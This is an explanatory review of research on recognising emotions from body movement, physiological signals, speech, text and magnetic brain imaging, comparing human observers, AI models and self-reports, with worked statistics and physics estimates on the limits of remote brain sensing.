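*Toward an Asian-based bodily movement database for emotional communication* (Cheng, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people recognise emotions from body movement alone, using clips that had not been selected for clarity. The researchers recorded six professional Japanese performers in motion-capture suits, which track markers on the body. Each performer invented three situations for each of seven emotions and three neutral ones. The researchers turned the recordings into moving dots on a screen, and 22 observers from Hong Kong, Japan and Taiwan chose among eight options, the seven emotions and neutral. They were right 41.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing.

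Accuracy varied widely around that average. Observers correctly identified 65% of the neutral clips, 56% of the fearful ones and 55% of the angry ones. Accuracy was between 36% and 40% for sadness, joy and surprise, and only about 21% for disgust and contempt. Observers called 44% of the contemptuous performances neutral, about twice the share they recognised as contempt.

Even for the same emotion, recognition varied widely between performances. Three performers chose eating as a situation for portraying joy. Observers recognised the joy 96% of the time in one performance, 41% in another and 5% in the third. A system that learned to recognise enjoyment of a meal from the first performance would presumably fail on the third.

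Volkova and colleagues tested movements closer to ordinary behaviour. In their first experiment, eight amateur actors performed short scenes in which they imagined being alone, and observers of the stick figures chose the right emotion from ten options 35% of the time. The second experiment used 1,700 recordings, 81% of which came from the same actors reading fairy tales aloud. The actors could convey emotion with their faces, voices and words as well as their bodies, as people usually can. Accuracy fell to 18% with eleven options, and observers did worse than chance on disgust, relief and surprise.

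The number of options differs between these experiments, so it helps to ask how far the observers got from guessing towards a perfect score:

(accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

This comes to about 0.33 for the Japanese performers, 0.28 for the short scenes and 0.10 for the recordings of mostly storytelling. Bodies carried much less information about emotion when the performers had other ways to express it. The drop may not be due entirely to the storytelling, because the second experiment also added a neutral option and limited how often people could watch each clip. Still, it suggests that emotions may be hard to read from the posture of a person who is simply talking.

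Restricting people's movement can also make their emotions harder to recognise. In *Body Matters in Emotion* (Reed, Moody and colleagues, 2020), non-disabled students expressed six emotions to a faceless mannequin, either standing or sitting in a wheelchair with an elastic band holding the torso in place. A different group of 22 students then watched silent clips filmed from the side and chose from ten options. They recognised 46% of the emotions in the standing clips and 30% in the wheelchair clips, with the largest drops for anger and disgust. The students in wheelchairs were as confident as the standing students that they had conveyed their emotions.

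These clips showed the face as well as the body, so the 46% isn't comparable with the figures for dots and stick figures. The two conditions also showed different students, with only four clips for each emotion in each condition, so some of the gap may come from differences between the students. No wheelchair users took part, and people who have used a wheelchair for years may have developed other ways of showing what they feel. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a system trained on people who stand and move freely will misread people who can't, and that those people won't know it.

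As with posed faces, the correct answer in all of these experiments with performers was the emotion the performers were supposed to show, whether or not they felt it.

### Heart rate, sweat and breathing

Some bodily changes are hard for an onlooker to see but easy for a sensor to measure. The autonomic nervous system, which regulates internal organs without conscious effort, speeds up or slows the heart and activates the sweat glands. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, so two electrodes and a tiny current can detect it. Sensors can also record how fast and how deeply someone breathes. People have less control over most of these signals than over their faces, which makes the signals appealing when someone may be hiding their feelings.

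The three accounts of emotion make different predictions about bodily signals too. If anger has its own bodily response, as basic emotion theorists think, a sensor might identify it from a characteristic combination of heart rate, sweating and breathing. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations*, call this the fingerprint hypothesis and also attribute it to appraisal theories that treat appraisals as causes. Constructionists expect the bodily response, like facial expressions, to vary with the situation, which Siegel and colleagues call the population hypothesis. An angry person may shout, cry, freeze or laugh, and each of these makes different demands on the heart and lungs.

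They tested the two hypotheses with a meta-analysis of 202 studies that had induced emotions in healthy adults in the laboratory and measured the autonomic response. Average effects increased for 59% of the autonomic measures across the emotion categories. But the pattern of effects did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, even when the researchers used a classifier to look for combinations of measures.

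Results for the same emotion also differed from study to study. For more than half of the effects, at least 30% of the variation in results went beyond what chance differences between samples would produce (a share known as I²). How the studies induced the emotion, such as by showing films or asking people to imagine a scene, explained little of the variation. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results made the effects smaller still.

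Barrett is one of the two senior authors, and the results favour her theory. The psychologist Robert Levenson has long defended a weaker version of the fingerprint hypothesis that could still be true despite these results. He argues that laboratory methods such as looking at pictures may be too weak to produce the full response, and that the fingerprints would appear in real life. Siegel and colleagues' finding about induction methods counts somewhat against this, since stronger methods should have produced clearer patterns. It doesn't rule it out, because no ethics committee would let researchers make volunteers as frightened as someone whose brakes have failed. Defenders of the hypothesis would have to find fingerprints in recordings of strong emotions outside the laboratory. If those recordings also showed no pattern common to different people, the hypothesis would be hard to sustain.

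As with faces, averaging results across people can hide a pattern that is reliable within one person, such as a heart that always slows in anger. Siegel and colleagues left valence and arousal for a separate report, so their results don't rule out using autonomic signals to measure how activated someone is, which seems to me the more promising use.

Movement makes even arousal hard to infer from heart rate, because the heart also beats faster to supply the muscles. A tennis player's heart will be pounding after a long rally whether she won or lost it, and the colleague's heart rate will rise if she runs up the stairs. A wristband that also records motion can correct for some of this, but not for the effects of coffee or a hot office.

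An emotion-sensing wristband can work well on the people whose data trained it and still fail on someone new, so it matters whose data its makers tested it on. Suppose Anna's heart beats 60 times a minute when she is calm and 70 when she is angry, while Ben's beats 75 and 85 times. A program that can tell their recordings apart could learn to label Anna angry above 65 and Ben angry above 80, and would always be right about them. But if a third person, Carla, puts on the wristband and her heart rate is 74, she is angry by Anna's threshold and calm by Ben's. A single threshold of 72.5 for everyone would always label Anna calm and Ben angry, so it would be right about them half the time.

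This can make a published accuracy very misleading. Researchers often have long recordings from a few people. If they cut these into short segments and randomly assign the segments to training and testing, every person appears in both sets, and the program can do well partly by recognising whose body it is measuring. Testing it on people whose data wasn't used in training prevents this. Measuring Carla's resting heart rate first would help with the original problem, because anger added ten beats for both Anna and Ben. But it would only work if Carla's heart also speeds up when she is angry, and the variation Siegel and colleagues found is a reason not to assume it does.

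A wristband that its owner trains over several months only has to work for her, so it should be tested on days it wasn't trained on rather than on new people. In either kind of test, the labels matter as much as how the recordings are divided between training and testing. If researchers label every recording from a timed arithmetic test as "stress", a program can score well by detecting that someone is doing arithmetic under time pressure, even if that person enjoys it.

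## How closely people and machines match a person's own report

Most of the observers in the experiments above were judging actors, or tennis players whom nobody had asked about their feelings. Psychologists can instead film people in conversation, ask them what they were feeling, and measure how closely observers' judgements match the answers. This closeness is called empathic accuracy. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can also use the skill to do harm, even though its name suggests kindness.

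### Two ways of scoring an observer

In the early 1990s, the psychologist William Ickes developed one way to measure how accurately observers infer a person's thoughts and feelings. A camera records a conversation. One speaker then watches the recording, stops it wherever she remembers having had a thought or feeling, and writes it down. An observer, either the person she was talking to or a stranger, watches the same recording up to each of those points and writes down what she seemed to be thinking or feeling. Independent coders then rate how well each guess matches what she wrote.

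Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, filmed students trying to persuade each other which films of the past ten years had been the most influential. They chose 16 moments from six of the students. In half, the student had reported a clear thought ("Why am I doing this?"), and in the other half a clear feeling ("beaten"). Observers guessed what the student had reported at each moment, and each guess could earn up to two points. When one student had written "BORED!", a guess that the student was uninterested, bored and uncomfortable earned two points, "calm, just listening; no emotion" earned one, and "kind of interested" earned none. The 197 observers averaged 6.87 points out of 32, or 21%, though some had only a transcript or a silent film.

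That 21% isn't comparable with the percentages from multiple-choice tests, because the observers had no list to choose from. Someone who knew nothing could still score a few points by writing "bored" every time. The figures commonly quoted from Ickes's research are about 20% for strangers and 30 to 35% for close friends and married couples. Friends may do better partly because they know more to begin with, such as how a colleague feels about working overtime. In terms of Bayes' rule, they start from a better base rate, and they may be no better than strangers at reading a scowl. People can even guess better than chance how a close friend or relative is feeling when that person is somewhere else.

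The other method measures only valence, but measures it continuously. *Not As Good as You Think?* (Devlin, Zaki and colleagues, 2014) used films of people describing events in their lives, such as winning a ballet scholarship or the death of a parent. Each speaker first watched her own film and moved a slider along a nine-point scale, from extremely negative to extremely positive, to show how she had felt while talking. Observers then watched the film and used the same scale to show how they thought she felt. The researchers averaged both sets of ratings over two-second periods and correlated them. For each observer, the three-minute film about the parent's death gives about 90 pairs of averages, which produce one correlation.

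Because the score is a correlation, an observer can score well by noticing when a feeling changes, even if all their ratings are too pleasant. The score also compares each speaker only with herself, so it avoids the problem of Anna's still face and Ben's mobile one. But valence alone doesn't distinguish grief from fury, which may be why the two methods can give unrelated results. Hodges and colleagues know of one study in which a researcher used both methods, and the scores were uncorrelated.

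Both methods usually show the observer a recording, which *Eyes on you* compares to listening to a monologue. *Empathy for pain persists across live two-way video interactions* (2026) tested whether pain is easier to judge in a live conversation and found almost no difference. Observers' ratings correlated with the other person's own ratings at .65 on live calls and .64 on recordings. Overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out, so the average difference between the two ratings was within two points on a 100-point scale, even though the differences had a standard deviation of about 16 points.

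### Taking away the picture or the words

Many people expect feelings to show more in the body than in speech. When Hall and Schmid Mast asked 19 adults who weren't psychologists, ten said nonverbal cues express feelings more than thoughts, nine said they express both equally, and none said they express thoughts more. Only one of the 19 thought words express feelings more than thoughts.

Researchers can test this belief by removing one source of information at a time. In 1999, Gesn and Ickes gave some observers the full film, some only the sound, and some the picture with the speech filtered so that they could hear the tone of voice but not make out the words. The two groups that could understand the words scored about the same, and far higher than the third. But the third group may have done badly because filtering distorts the voice and makes it frustrating to listen to.

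Hall and Schmid Mast therefore used a silent film instead, and gave another group only a transcript. Hodges and Kezer (2021) summarise the results in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*. Observers with only the sound did about as well as those with both sound and picture. Observers with the transcript did worse than either group, but better than those with the silent film. Tone of voice seems to add something to the words, although reading a transcript is also harder than listening. The picture added little for people who could hear, but it did carry some information, since observers of the silent film still scored above zero.

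Ickes's method may favour words because it asks about thoughts as well as feelings. Yet under the standard instructions, Hall and Schmid Mast's observers found feelings no harder to guess than thoughts. When told to guess only feelings, observers seemed to pay more attention to visual cues and less to the words, even though the words were more informative. The continuous method avoids the objection because it asks only about valence. *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy* (Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner, 2009) used it to compare sight, sound and both together, and also found that sound, especially words, was critical.

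A later experiment, *The contribution of linguistic and visual cues*, again found that observers judged speakers' feelings more accurately when they had sound, and that adding the picture did not help. The observers' heart rates moved in step with the speakers' more often when they had only the picture, even though their judgments were less accurate then.

Hodges and Kezer studied how much observers relied on a speaker's words by showing 326 White American students interviews with nine men who had grown up in the Middle East. The students whose guesses stayed closer to what a man was saying at that moment were more accurate. So were those whose guesses fitted American stereotypes of Middle Eastern men. The students apparently combined what they heard with what they already believed about such men. The researchers had not expected the stereotypes to help, and suggest that they may have been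 less negative than assumed.

Much of what people call reading body language is therefore probably listening. Someone who leaves a meeting sure that a colleague is unhappy may think he could tell from her slumped shoulders, when he mostly relied on what she said. The tennis experiment showed that people are poor judges of where such impressions come from.

All these experiments used people who were talking, often about the subject of their feelings. An observer has no words to go on when a colleague scowls silently at her screen. The speakers also heard their own words again while reporting what they had felt, which may have biased their reports towards what they had said and made words seem somewhat more informative than they are.

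### What a machine learns from observers' labels

Recordings with self-reports are rare, so most emotion-recognition programs learn from recordings that observers have labelled. During training, a program adjusts itself until its outputs come close to the labels. If it minimises the squared error, then the best it can do with a recording x is to output the average label that observers would give it:

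f(x) = E[observer's label | x]

E stands for the expected, or average, value. Someone who wants to know what the person felt needs E[self-report | x] instead. More data and a larger model bring a program closer to the first quantity but do not narrow the gap between the two.

The tennis photographs show how training a program on observers' ratings could go wrong. The faces held some information about who had won, but the observers did not use it. The program would learn to ignore that information too, because using it would make its outputs match the ratings less closely.

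Sometimes the right thing to predict is what observers will think a person feels. Someone checking whether her email sounds angry wants to know how readers will take it, whatever she felt while writing it. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* reports that the language model GPT-4 agreed more closely with people's judgements of others' emotions than with their assessments of their own, and argues that the average observer's standpoint may suit many applications better. That standpoint works much less well for an assistant that acts on how good or bad a colleague actually feels.

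### Speech scored against the speaker's own ratings

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured how much accuracy such programs lose when they are scored against self-reports instead of observers' labels. They trained one program on sound and two on transcripts, using 237 hours of podcasts that observers had rated for arousal and valence. They also tried language models without further training. Then they tested the programs on two other collections of speech in which the speakers had rated themselves.

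One collection, MuSE, contains 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each. The speakers rated their arousal and valence right after each monologue. The other, IEMOCAP, contains acted conversations. Its speakers rated themselves after watching the recordings, in segments averaging about four seconds. The table shows agreement with these self-reports, measured by the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC).

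| Agreement with self-report (CCC) | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Unscripted monologues: observers | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| Unscripted monologues: programs | 0.01 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.34 |
| Acted conversations: observers | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Acted conversations: programs | 0.17 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.42 |

For the unscripted monologues, the sound-based program's arousal ratings agreed with observers' labels at 0.48 but with the speakers' own ratings at only 0.03. The program had learned which voices sound excited, but this was almost no help in identifying who felt excited. The observers were no better at matching the speakers' ratings. One possible reason is that people can feel tense while speaking calmly. Another is that a single rating has to cover two minutes of speech, and one speaker's 7 for arousal may be another's 5.

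For valence, most of the programs scored around 0.3, and the best nearly matched the observers' 0.35. Imitating the observers more closely could therefore hardly have improved the result. Further training on the self-reports from the acted conversations helped little. It gave one of the text programs the best valence score, 0.34, but cut the sound-based program's score from 0.26 to 0.04.

The programs did much better on some passages than on others. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate from 1 to 5 how personally significant each passage was to the speaker, based partly on whether the speaker was describing something real or hypothetical. On the unscripted monologues, the same model's agreement with self-reported valence was 0.8 for passages it rated 5, 0.49 for those it rated 4, and near zero for those it rated 1 or 2. On the acted conversations, agreement was 0.7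 for passages rated 5 and 0.65 for those rated 4.

El-Tawil and colleagues suggest that people show their feelings more openly when the subject matters to them. That is plausible, but the way CCC works could produce part of the same pattern. Suppose that a program's errors average zero, are unrelated to the self-reports, and have the same standard deviation, e, for every passage. If s is the standard deviation of the self-reports, then

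CCC = 2s² ÷ (2s² + e²)

If the program's errors are two points and self-reports vary by only one point, as they might when people talk about unimportant things, the CCC is 2/6, or 0.33. If self-reports vary by three points and the errors stay the same size, the CCC is 18/22, or 0.82. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence in the monologues. But the most significant passages could include both the happiest and the unhappiest ones, which would widen the range of self-reports without producing a correlation.

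The finding could be useful even if a wider range explains much of the improvement. A system can estimate significance from a transcript without questioning the speaker, so it could offer a guess about valence when someone describes her divorce and make none when she describes her commute. The significance ratings would first need a better test, because the researchers checked only a random tenth of them by hand for obvious errors.

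### Ratings made at the time and after re-watching

The table also shows that observers agreed far better with the speakers in the acted conversations. El-Tawil and colleagues think this is probably because those speakers rated themselves after watching the recordings. A person who has just finished speaking can report a racing heart or a worry that she never mentioned. When she watches the recording later, some of that has faded, and she sees and hears the same face, voice and words as any observer, so her ratings move somewhat towards other people's.

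The two collections differ in other ways that could produce the same result. Actors try to make an emotion visible, so an actor who rates her own performance may partly be rating how well she conveyed it. Her rating also covers a few seconds of speech rather than two minutes. To isolate the effect of re-watching, researchers would have to collect both kinds of rating from the same speakers about the same recordings.

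If re-watching does raise agreement, it also makes the human observers in the earlier experiments look more accurate than they otherwise would. In the continuous method, speakers rate their feelings while watching themselves, and in Ickes's method they write down their thoughts while doing so. Hall and Schmid Mast told their speakers to report only what they distinctly remembered from the conversation, which may have reduced the problem. Higher agreement doesn't mean that the later rating is more accurate than the original one, and a later section discusses how far to trust either.

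### Writers and their readers

Since words carry so much of the information, written text is a fair test of what observers and machines can do without a face or a voice. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States. The writers labelled each post with every emotion they believed it expressed, choosing from a list of 27 plus "neutral". For each post, three readers of the writer's own age group, gender and race did the same, as did three readers who differed from the writer on at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled every post. The researchers then took a majority vote within each group.

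| Average over emotions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers similar to the writer | .38 | .29 | .32 |
| Readers different from the writer | .36 | .24 | .28 |
| Language models | .38 | .50 | .40 |

The models scored higher because they found more of the emotions that writers had ticked. When they named an emotion, they were right no more often than the similar readers. Some of their lead may come from the voting, because three people choosing from a long list often fail to reach a majority on any emotion, whereas the models tended to agree with one another. Similar readers matched or outperformed the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race improved their results only slightly.

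Readers and models did best when the writer used an explicit word such as "happy" or "thank you". One writer said that their pet was a dove, added a smiley, and ticked love, excitement and optimism, none of which was clear from the words. Reddit comments were also difficult, perhaps because readers could not see the surrounding discussions. Other writers ticked "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) also found that outside readers judged some customer-service chat messages neutral when the customers had reported annoyance.

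Li and colleagues asked writers what emotions their posts expressed, and some posts were up to a year old by then. Writers may have ticked an emotion they meant to convey but did not feel, or forgotten one they did feel. The low scores are therefore evidence that readers miss what writers mean, but only indirect evidence about how well readers would detect what writers feel.

*Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) compared people and machines more directly. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini were given transcripts of people telling emotional stories about their own lives. They judged the speakers' emotions at least as accurately as 127 students, some of whom read the same transcripts while others watched the original videos. This fits the experiments in which observers were almost as accurate without the picture. It also suggests that people miss some of the emotional information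 in the words.

### Tests of the newest models

Language models do very well on some similar-sounding tests that don't check answers against a person's own report of their feelings. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025), six models averaged 81% on five standard tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) found that models came close to experts in judging whether a reply was supportive. A model can identify the answer that a test's makers consider correct, or the reply that would comfort most people, and still be wrong about how a particular person feels.

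Multimodal models can process pictures, sound and text together, so they could in principle use much the same cues as a friend to infer a person's feelings. As of October 2026, however, there appears to be no published test that compares a 2026 multimodal model's guesses about a filmed person's emotions with that person's own report. The closest tests each lack some part of this design.

Some studies score models only on how well they judge appearances. *Chehre* (2026) asked several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to name the visible expression in short videos. Gemini did best, but overall accuracy was low. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares models with psychologists who rated 2,500 computer-generated portraits. The portraits don't show real people, so there are no feelings to check the ratings against. The paper argues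 that some models look worse than they are because the benchmark requires exactly 25 emotions for each face, so a model that would otherwise list three must add 22 more.

Other tests do use self-reports, but from people whom the model never sees. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) had models estimate what viewers would feel while watching a clip, and found that the overall pattern of estimates across clips strongly resembled that of the viewers' ratings. Predicting individuals' responses seems to be harder. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), 673 people reported how they perceived short videos, and Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni predicted their answers from the videos and a profile of each person. The models' predictions matched people's answers substantially less closely than people's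 answers matched one another.

Some evidence also suggests that models, like people, get more from words than from pictures. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) compared models with human coders on speeches in parliament. On how positive or negative a speech was, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.87 from the transcript but only 0.60 from the video. Human coders also agreed with one another less about the videos than about the transcripts, but the difference was less than half as large. Newer models may have a smaller gap between transcript and video. A test of this would use speakers who rated their own feelings as they went along, and would give the model the transcript, the sound and the silent video separately, as Hall and Schmid Mast did with their students.

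## Measuring brain activity from outside with magnetic fields

Researchers can use magnetism in two ways to follow brain activity from outside the head, even when a person says nothing and keeps her face still. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) applies a strong magnetic field and tracks changes in blood oxygen. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the very weak magnetic field that electrical currents in the brain produce, without applying a field of its own.

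fMRI works because blood behaves differently in a magnetic field once it has given up its oxygen. The scanner's magnet lines up some of the hydrogen nuclei in the head, radio pulses tip them over, and they give off a radio signal as they recover. Blood without oxygen disturbs the field around it and weakens that signal. When neurons in one region become more active, the vessels there deliver more fresh blood than the neurons need, so the signal rises slightly. The rise peaks about five seconds after the activity that caused it. Someone listening to speech hears ten or more words in that time, and fMRI blurs the responses to them together. It would blur a moment of fright in the same way, though probably not an hour of irritation.

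MEG is much faster than fMRI because the magnetic field changes as soon as the currents do. *Superconducting Quantum Magnetometers for Brain Investigations* puts its resolution at about a millisecond in time and 2 to 5 mm in space. fMRI can also locate activity to within a few millimetres. Electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages with electrodes on the scalp, is as fast as MEG but worse at locating activity. Milena Kaestner, who directs a brain-imaging laboratory at Stanford, explains in the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *A brain-imaging ‘Goldilocks’* (2026) that the tissues of the head distort electrical signals much more than magnetic ones.

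Neither fMRI nor conventional MEG is practical in an office. In fMRI, the person lies in a narrow tunnel, and moving her head a few millimetres can spoil the images. In conventional MEG, she sits or lies with her head in a rigid helmet, inside a room shielded from other magnetic fields.

### From neurons to a field outside the head

A signal arriving at a neuron drives a small current along the cell. Pyramidal neurons, which are common in the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), each have a long branch at right angles to the cortical surface, so neighbouring branches are roughly parallel. When many of these neurons receive signals at the same moment, their currents flow in the same direction and their magnetic fields add up. Currents that flow in different directions or at different times largely cancel. *Brain Functional Connectivity Through Phase Coupling of Neuronal Oscillations* estimates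 that it takes tens of thousands of aligned neurons acting together to produce a detectable field, and *Music-Evoked Emotions* puts the number at about 100,000.

Physicists describe a patch of neurons by its dipole moment, Q, which is the current multiplied by the distance it travels. A typical value is 10 nanoampere-metres (nA·m). If 50,000 neurons produce it, each contributes 0.2 picoampere-metres.

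The magnetic field circles the current, as it does around a wire. A current parallel to the skull produces a field that leaves the head and re-enters it, so sensors outside the head can detect it, whereas a current pointing straight at the skull produces almost no field outside. Many pyramidal neurons lie in the walls of the cortex's folds, where their currents run roughly parallel to the skull, so MEG detects them fairly well.

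According to *Magnetoencephalography*, a review for radiologists, the brain's magnetic fields at the sensors range from about 10 femtotesla or less for ordinary responses to about 1,000 femtotesla for epileptic discharges. A femtotesla is 10⁻¹⁵ tesla. By comparison, a typical fMRI scanner applies a field of 1.5 tesla.

### Working back from the readings to the brain

At any one instant, MEG gives a single reading per sensor. *Connectome spectrum electromagnetic tomography* sets out the standard model of how these readings arise, which in simple notation is

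b = Lq + n

Here b is the list of readings, and q is the list of source strengths, one for each small patch of the brain. L is a table of numbers called the lead-field matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the reading sensor i would give if patch j had a strength of one unit and there were no other sources or noise. Researchers calculate L from the laws of electromagnetism and the shape of the head. The last term, n, is noise.

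Calculating b from q is easy. Researchers want to go the other way, from the readings to the sources, and this is called the inverse problem. The scanner that BCBL's *MEG* (2019) describes, at a research centre in San Sebastián in Spain, has 306 sensors. If a researcher divides the cortex into 10,000 patches, she has 306 equations for 10,000 unknowns. There are then at least 9,694 independent patterns of current, z, for which Lz = 0. Adding any of them to the real pattern changes nothing at the sensors:

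L(q + z) = Lq + Lz = Lq

A smaller example has one sensor and two patches. The deep patch is twice as far from the sensor as the near one, so the sensor responds to it a quarter as strongly, and L is the row (4, 1). A reading of 40 could come from the near patch alone at strength 10, the deep patch alone at strength 40, or both at strength 8. More sensors would help, because a deep source spreads its field over a wider area of the scalp. But a broad area of weak activity near the surface can produce a similar spread.

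To choose one answer, researchers have to add an assumption. One option is to assume that only one or two patches are active and search for the positions that fit best, which is reasonable just after a tap on the finger. Another is to prefer the weakest set of currents that explains the readings, by finding the q that minimises

‖b − Lq‖² + λ‖q‖²

The first term measures how badly q fits the readings, the second adds up the squared strengths of the sources, and λ sets the balance between them. With a very small λ, the answer to the two-patch example is about 9.4 for the near patch and 2.4 for the deep one. Their squares add up to 94, compared with 100 if only the near patch is active and 1,600 if only the deep one is. But if only the deep patch had been active, this answer would be badly wrong, and researchers couldn't tell from the readings. They can correct for the bias towards the surface,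 restrict the sources to the cortex, or use what they know about the brain's wiring. The resolution of a few millimetres quoted for MEG therefore depends partly on assumptions like these.

A decoder can skip the inverse problem and learn to map the readings directly to a label such as "angry". It needs no assumption about where the currents are, but it still can't recover information that never reached the sensors. If two brain states differ only by a current pattern z for which Lz = 0, their readings differ only by noise, and no amount of training data will help a decoder tell them apart.

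MEG is weakest deep in the brain, which could matter for inferring feelings because some of the structures that researchers associate with emotion, such as the amygdala, lie there. *The dual future of OPM-MEG* (Qin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings in which sensors outside the head picked up activity from the amygdala and hippocampus, as electrodes inside the head confirmed. But the sensors were picking up epileptic discharges, which are much stronger than ordinary brain activity.

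### Reading a brain from across a room

If MEG needs no contact with the head, one might imagine a sensor in the office ceiling that reads everyone's brain. A rough formula shows what it would have to detect. At a distance r from a source of strength Q, the field is at most about

B = μ₀Q ÷ (4πr²)

where μ₀ is a constant of nature and μ₀/4π is 10⁻⁷ in standard units. For a source of 10 nA·m at 4 cm, which is roughly the distance from the cortex to a sensor in a conventional helmet, this gives 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁸ ÷ 0.0016, or about 600 fT. At 1 m it gives 1 fT. The formula is generous because it ignores the currents that flow back through the surrounding tissue, whose field partly cancels the source's. The true field falls off faster with distance.

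The Earth's magnetic field is about 50 microtesla, or 50 billion femtotesla (fT). A steady field could be subtracted, so the main obstacle is fluctuation. Traffic, lifts and electrical wiring commonly change the field inside a building by a nanotesla (a million fT) or more.

Even without any of this interference, the sensor has noise of its own, which grows with the square root of the range of frequencies it records. Good superconducting sensors have a noise level of about 3 fT/√Hz, so recording frequencies up to 100 Hz gives about 3 × √100 = 30 fT of noise. Averaging over k repetitions of the same brain response divides this noise by √k.

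| Distance from source | Field (upper estimate) | Repetitions before the noise is no larger than the field |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | about 600 fT | 1 |
| 10 cm | 100 fT | 1 |
| 1 m | 1 fT | 900 |
| 3 m | about 0.11 fT | about 73,000 |

At one repetition every two seconds, 900 repetitions would take half an hour, and 73,000 would take about 40 hours. This can work for a response to a click, which a researcher can play as often as she likes, but not for the colleague's irritation at a particular email, which happens only once.

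If the sensors were across the room from the person, removing the interference would also remove most of the brain's signal. One common method is to place two sensors close together and subtract one reading from the other. This nearly cancels the field of a distant source, such as a lift 20 metres away, because the field is almost the same at both sensors. The same happens to the brain's field when the sensors are far from the head. If the second sensor is 2 cm farther from the source than the first, the subtraction keeps about 56% of the brain's field when the first sensor is 4 cm from the source, but only 4% when it is 1 m away. The sensors would also pick up the heart's field, which is far stronger than the brain's.

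Even the heart's magnetic field is hard to detect at a distance. In 2026, reports described a CIA device called Ghost Murmur that could supposedly find a person from very far away by the magnetic field of their heartbeat. Scientific American's *Is the ‘Ghost Murmur’ quantum device possible?* reports that physicists thought the public story clashed with the basic limits of magnetic sensing. According to *Ghost Murmur* (2026), scientists can usually measure the heart's field only within about 10 cm of the chest. A magnetic brain reader in the ceiling is therefore still imaginary, and a more sensitive sensor alone would not make it real.

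### Sensors that sit on the scalp

Because the sensor has to be close to the head, it helps if it can be worn. Conventional MEG uses superconducting quantum interference devices (SQUIDs), whose electrical output changes with the magnetic flux through a superconducting loop. They are extremely sensitive, with noise of 2 to 4 fT/√Hz, but Qin and colleagues explain that they work only at about −269°C. They therefore have to be cooled with liquid helium and separated from the scalp by several centimetres of insulation. The helmet is rigid and comes in one size, usually for adults.

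An optically pumped magnetometer, or OPM, needs no such cooling. *Opportunities for Quantum Sensing in Epilepsy Diagnostics* describes the usual design as a small glass cell of heated rubidium or caesium vapour with a laser shining through it. The laser lines up the spins of the atoms, a magnetic field makes the spins rotate, and the rotation changes how much light gets through. Commercial OPMs are noisier than SQUIDs, at 7 to 15 fT/√Hz, but they can sit within millimetres of the scalp.

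The rough formula shows how an OPM's extra noise trades off against its shorter distance from the source. For a source 2 cm below the scalp, a SQUID 3 cm above the scalp would measure 400 fT, and an OPM half a centimetre above it would measure 1,600 fT. If the SQUID's noise is 3 fT/√Hz and the OPM's is 10 fT/√Hz, the OPM has a slightly better signal-to-noise ratio. For a source 6 cm deep, the fields are about 120 and 240 fT, and the SQUID has the better ratio. These estimates leave out other brain activity, which often adds more noise than the sensor does. *Expanding the toolkit* argues that moving the sensors closer does improve sensitivity to deep structures, especially in small heads, which leave the largest gaps inside a fixed helmet.

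Wearable sensors also allow movement. In 2018, Boto and colleagues recorded interpretable brain responses from people who nodded, stretched, drank and played a ball game while wearing OPMs. The team worked inside a shielded room because the most sensitive OPMs stop working properly in a background field of more than a few nanotesla, about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's.

Since then, the number of sensors has grown and shielding has become lighter. Qin and colleagues describe systems with up to 384 channels, and comparisons in which OPMs and SQUIDs gave similar results for many people and tasks. They also describe two recent systems that worked without a shielded room. One used large coils to cancel the background field and tracked activity in the motor cortex, which controls movement, while someone used a smartphone in an ordinary office. Still, they call long whole-head recordings in unshielded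 everyday surroundings "an ambitious goal".

Most wearable MEG still depends on heavy equipment. The shielded room for the OPM system that Stanford unveiled in 2026 weighs 13,000 pounds. Britain's defence ministry has put more than £3 million into developing a mobile scanner that could examine soldiers minutes after an explosion, according to TecnoAndroid's *Lo scanner cerebrale quantistico che arriva sul campo*. As of October 2026, a person can move about while wearing the sensors, but usually only in a shielded room.

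Letting people move creates another problem for decoding feelings. Muscles and eyes also produce magnetic fields, and Qin and colleagues warn that their activity can vary along with the brain activity of interest. If people clench their jaws when angry, a decoder could learn to detect the clenched jaw and appear to detect anger from brain activity. To rule this out, researchers would have to record the muscles separately and check whether the brain signal adds any information about the feeling.

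### Decoding typed sentences

Some of the best evidence of how much information MEG carries comes from typing. Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, recorded 35 skilled typists in Spain, some with MEG, some with EEG and five with both. Each volunteer read a short sentence, waited, and typed it from memory without seeing the letters appear. The researchers, at Meta, used a decoder called Brain2Qwerty to predict which key was pressed from the half-second of brain activity around each keystroke.

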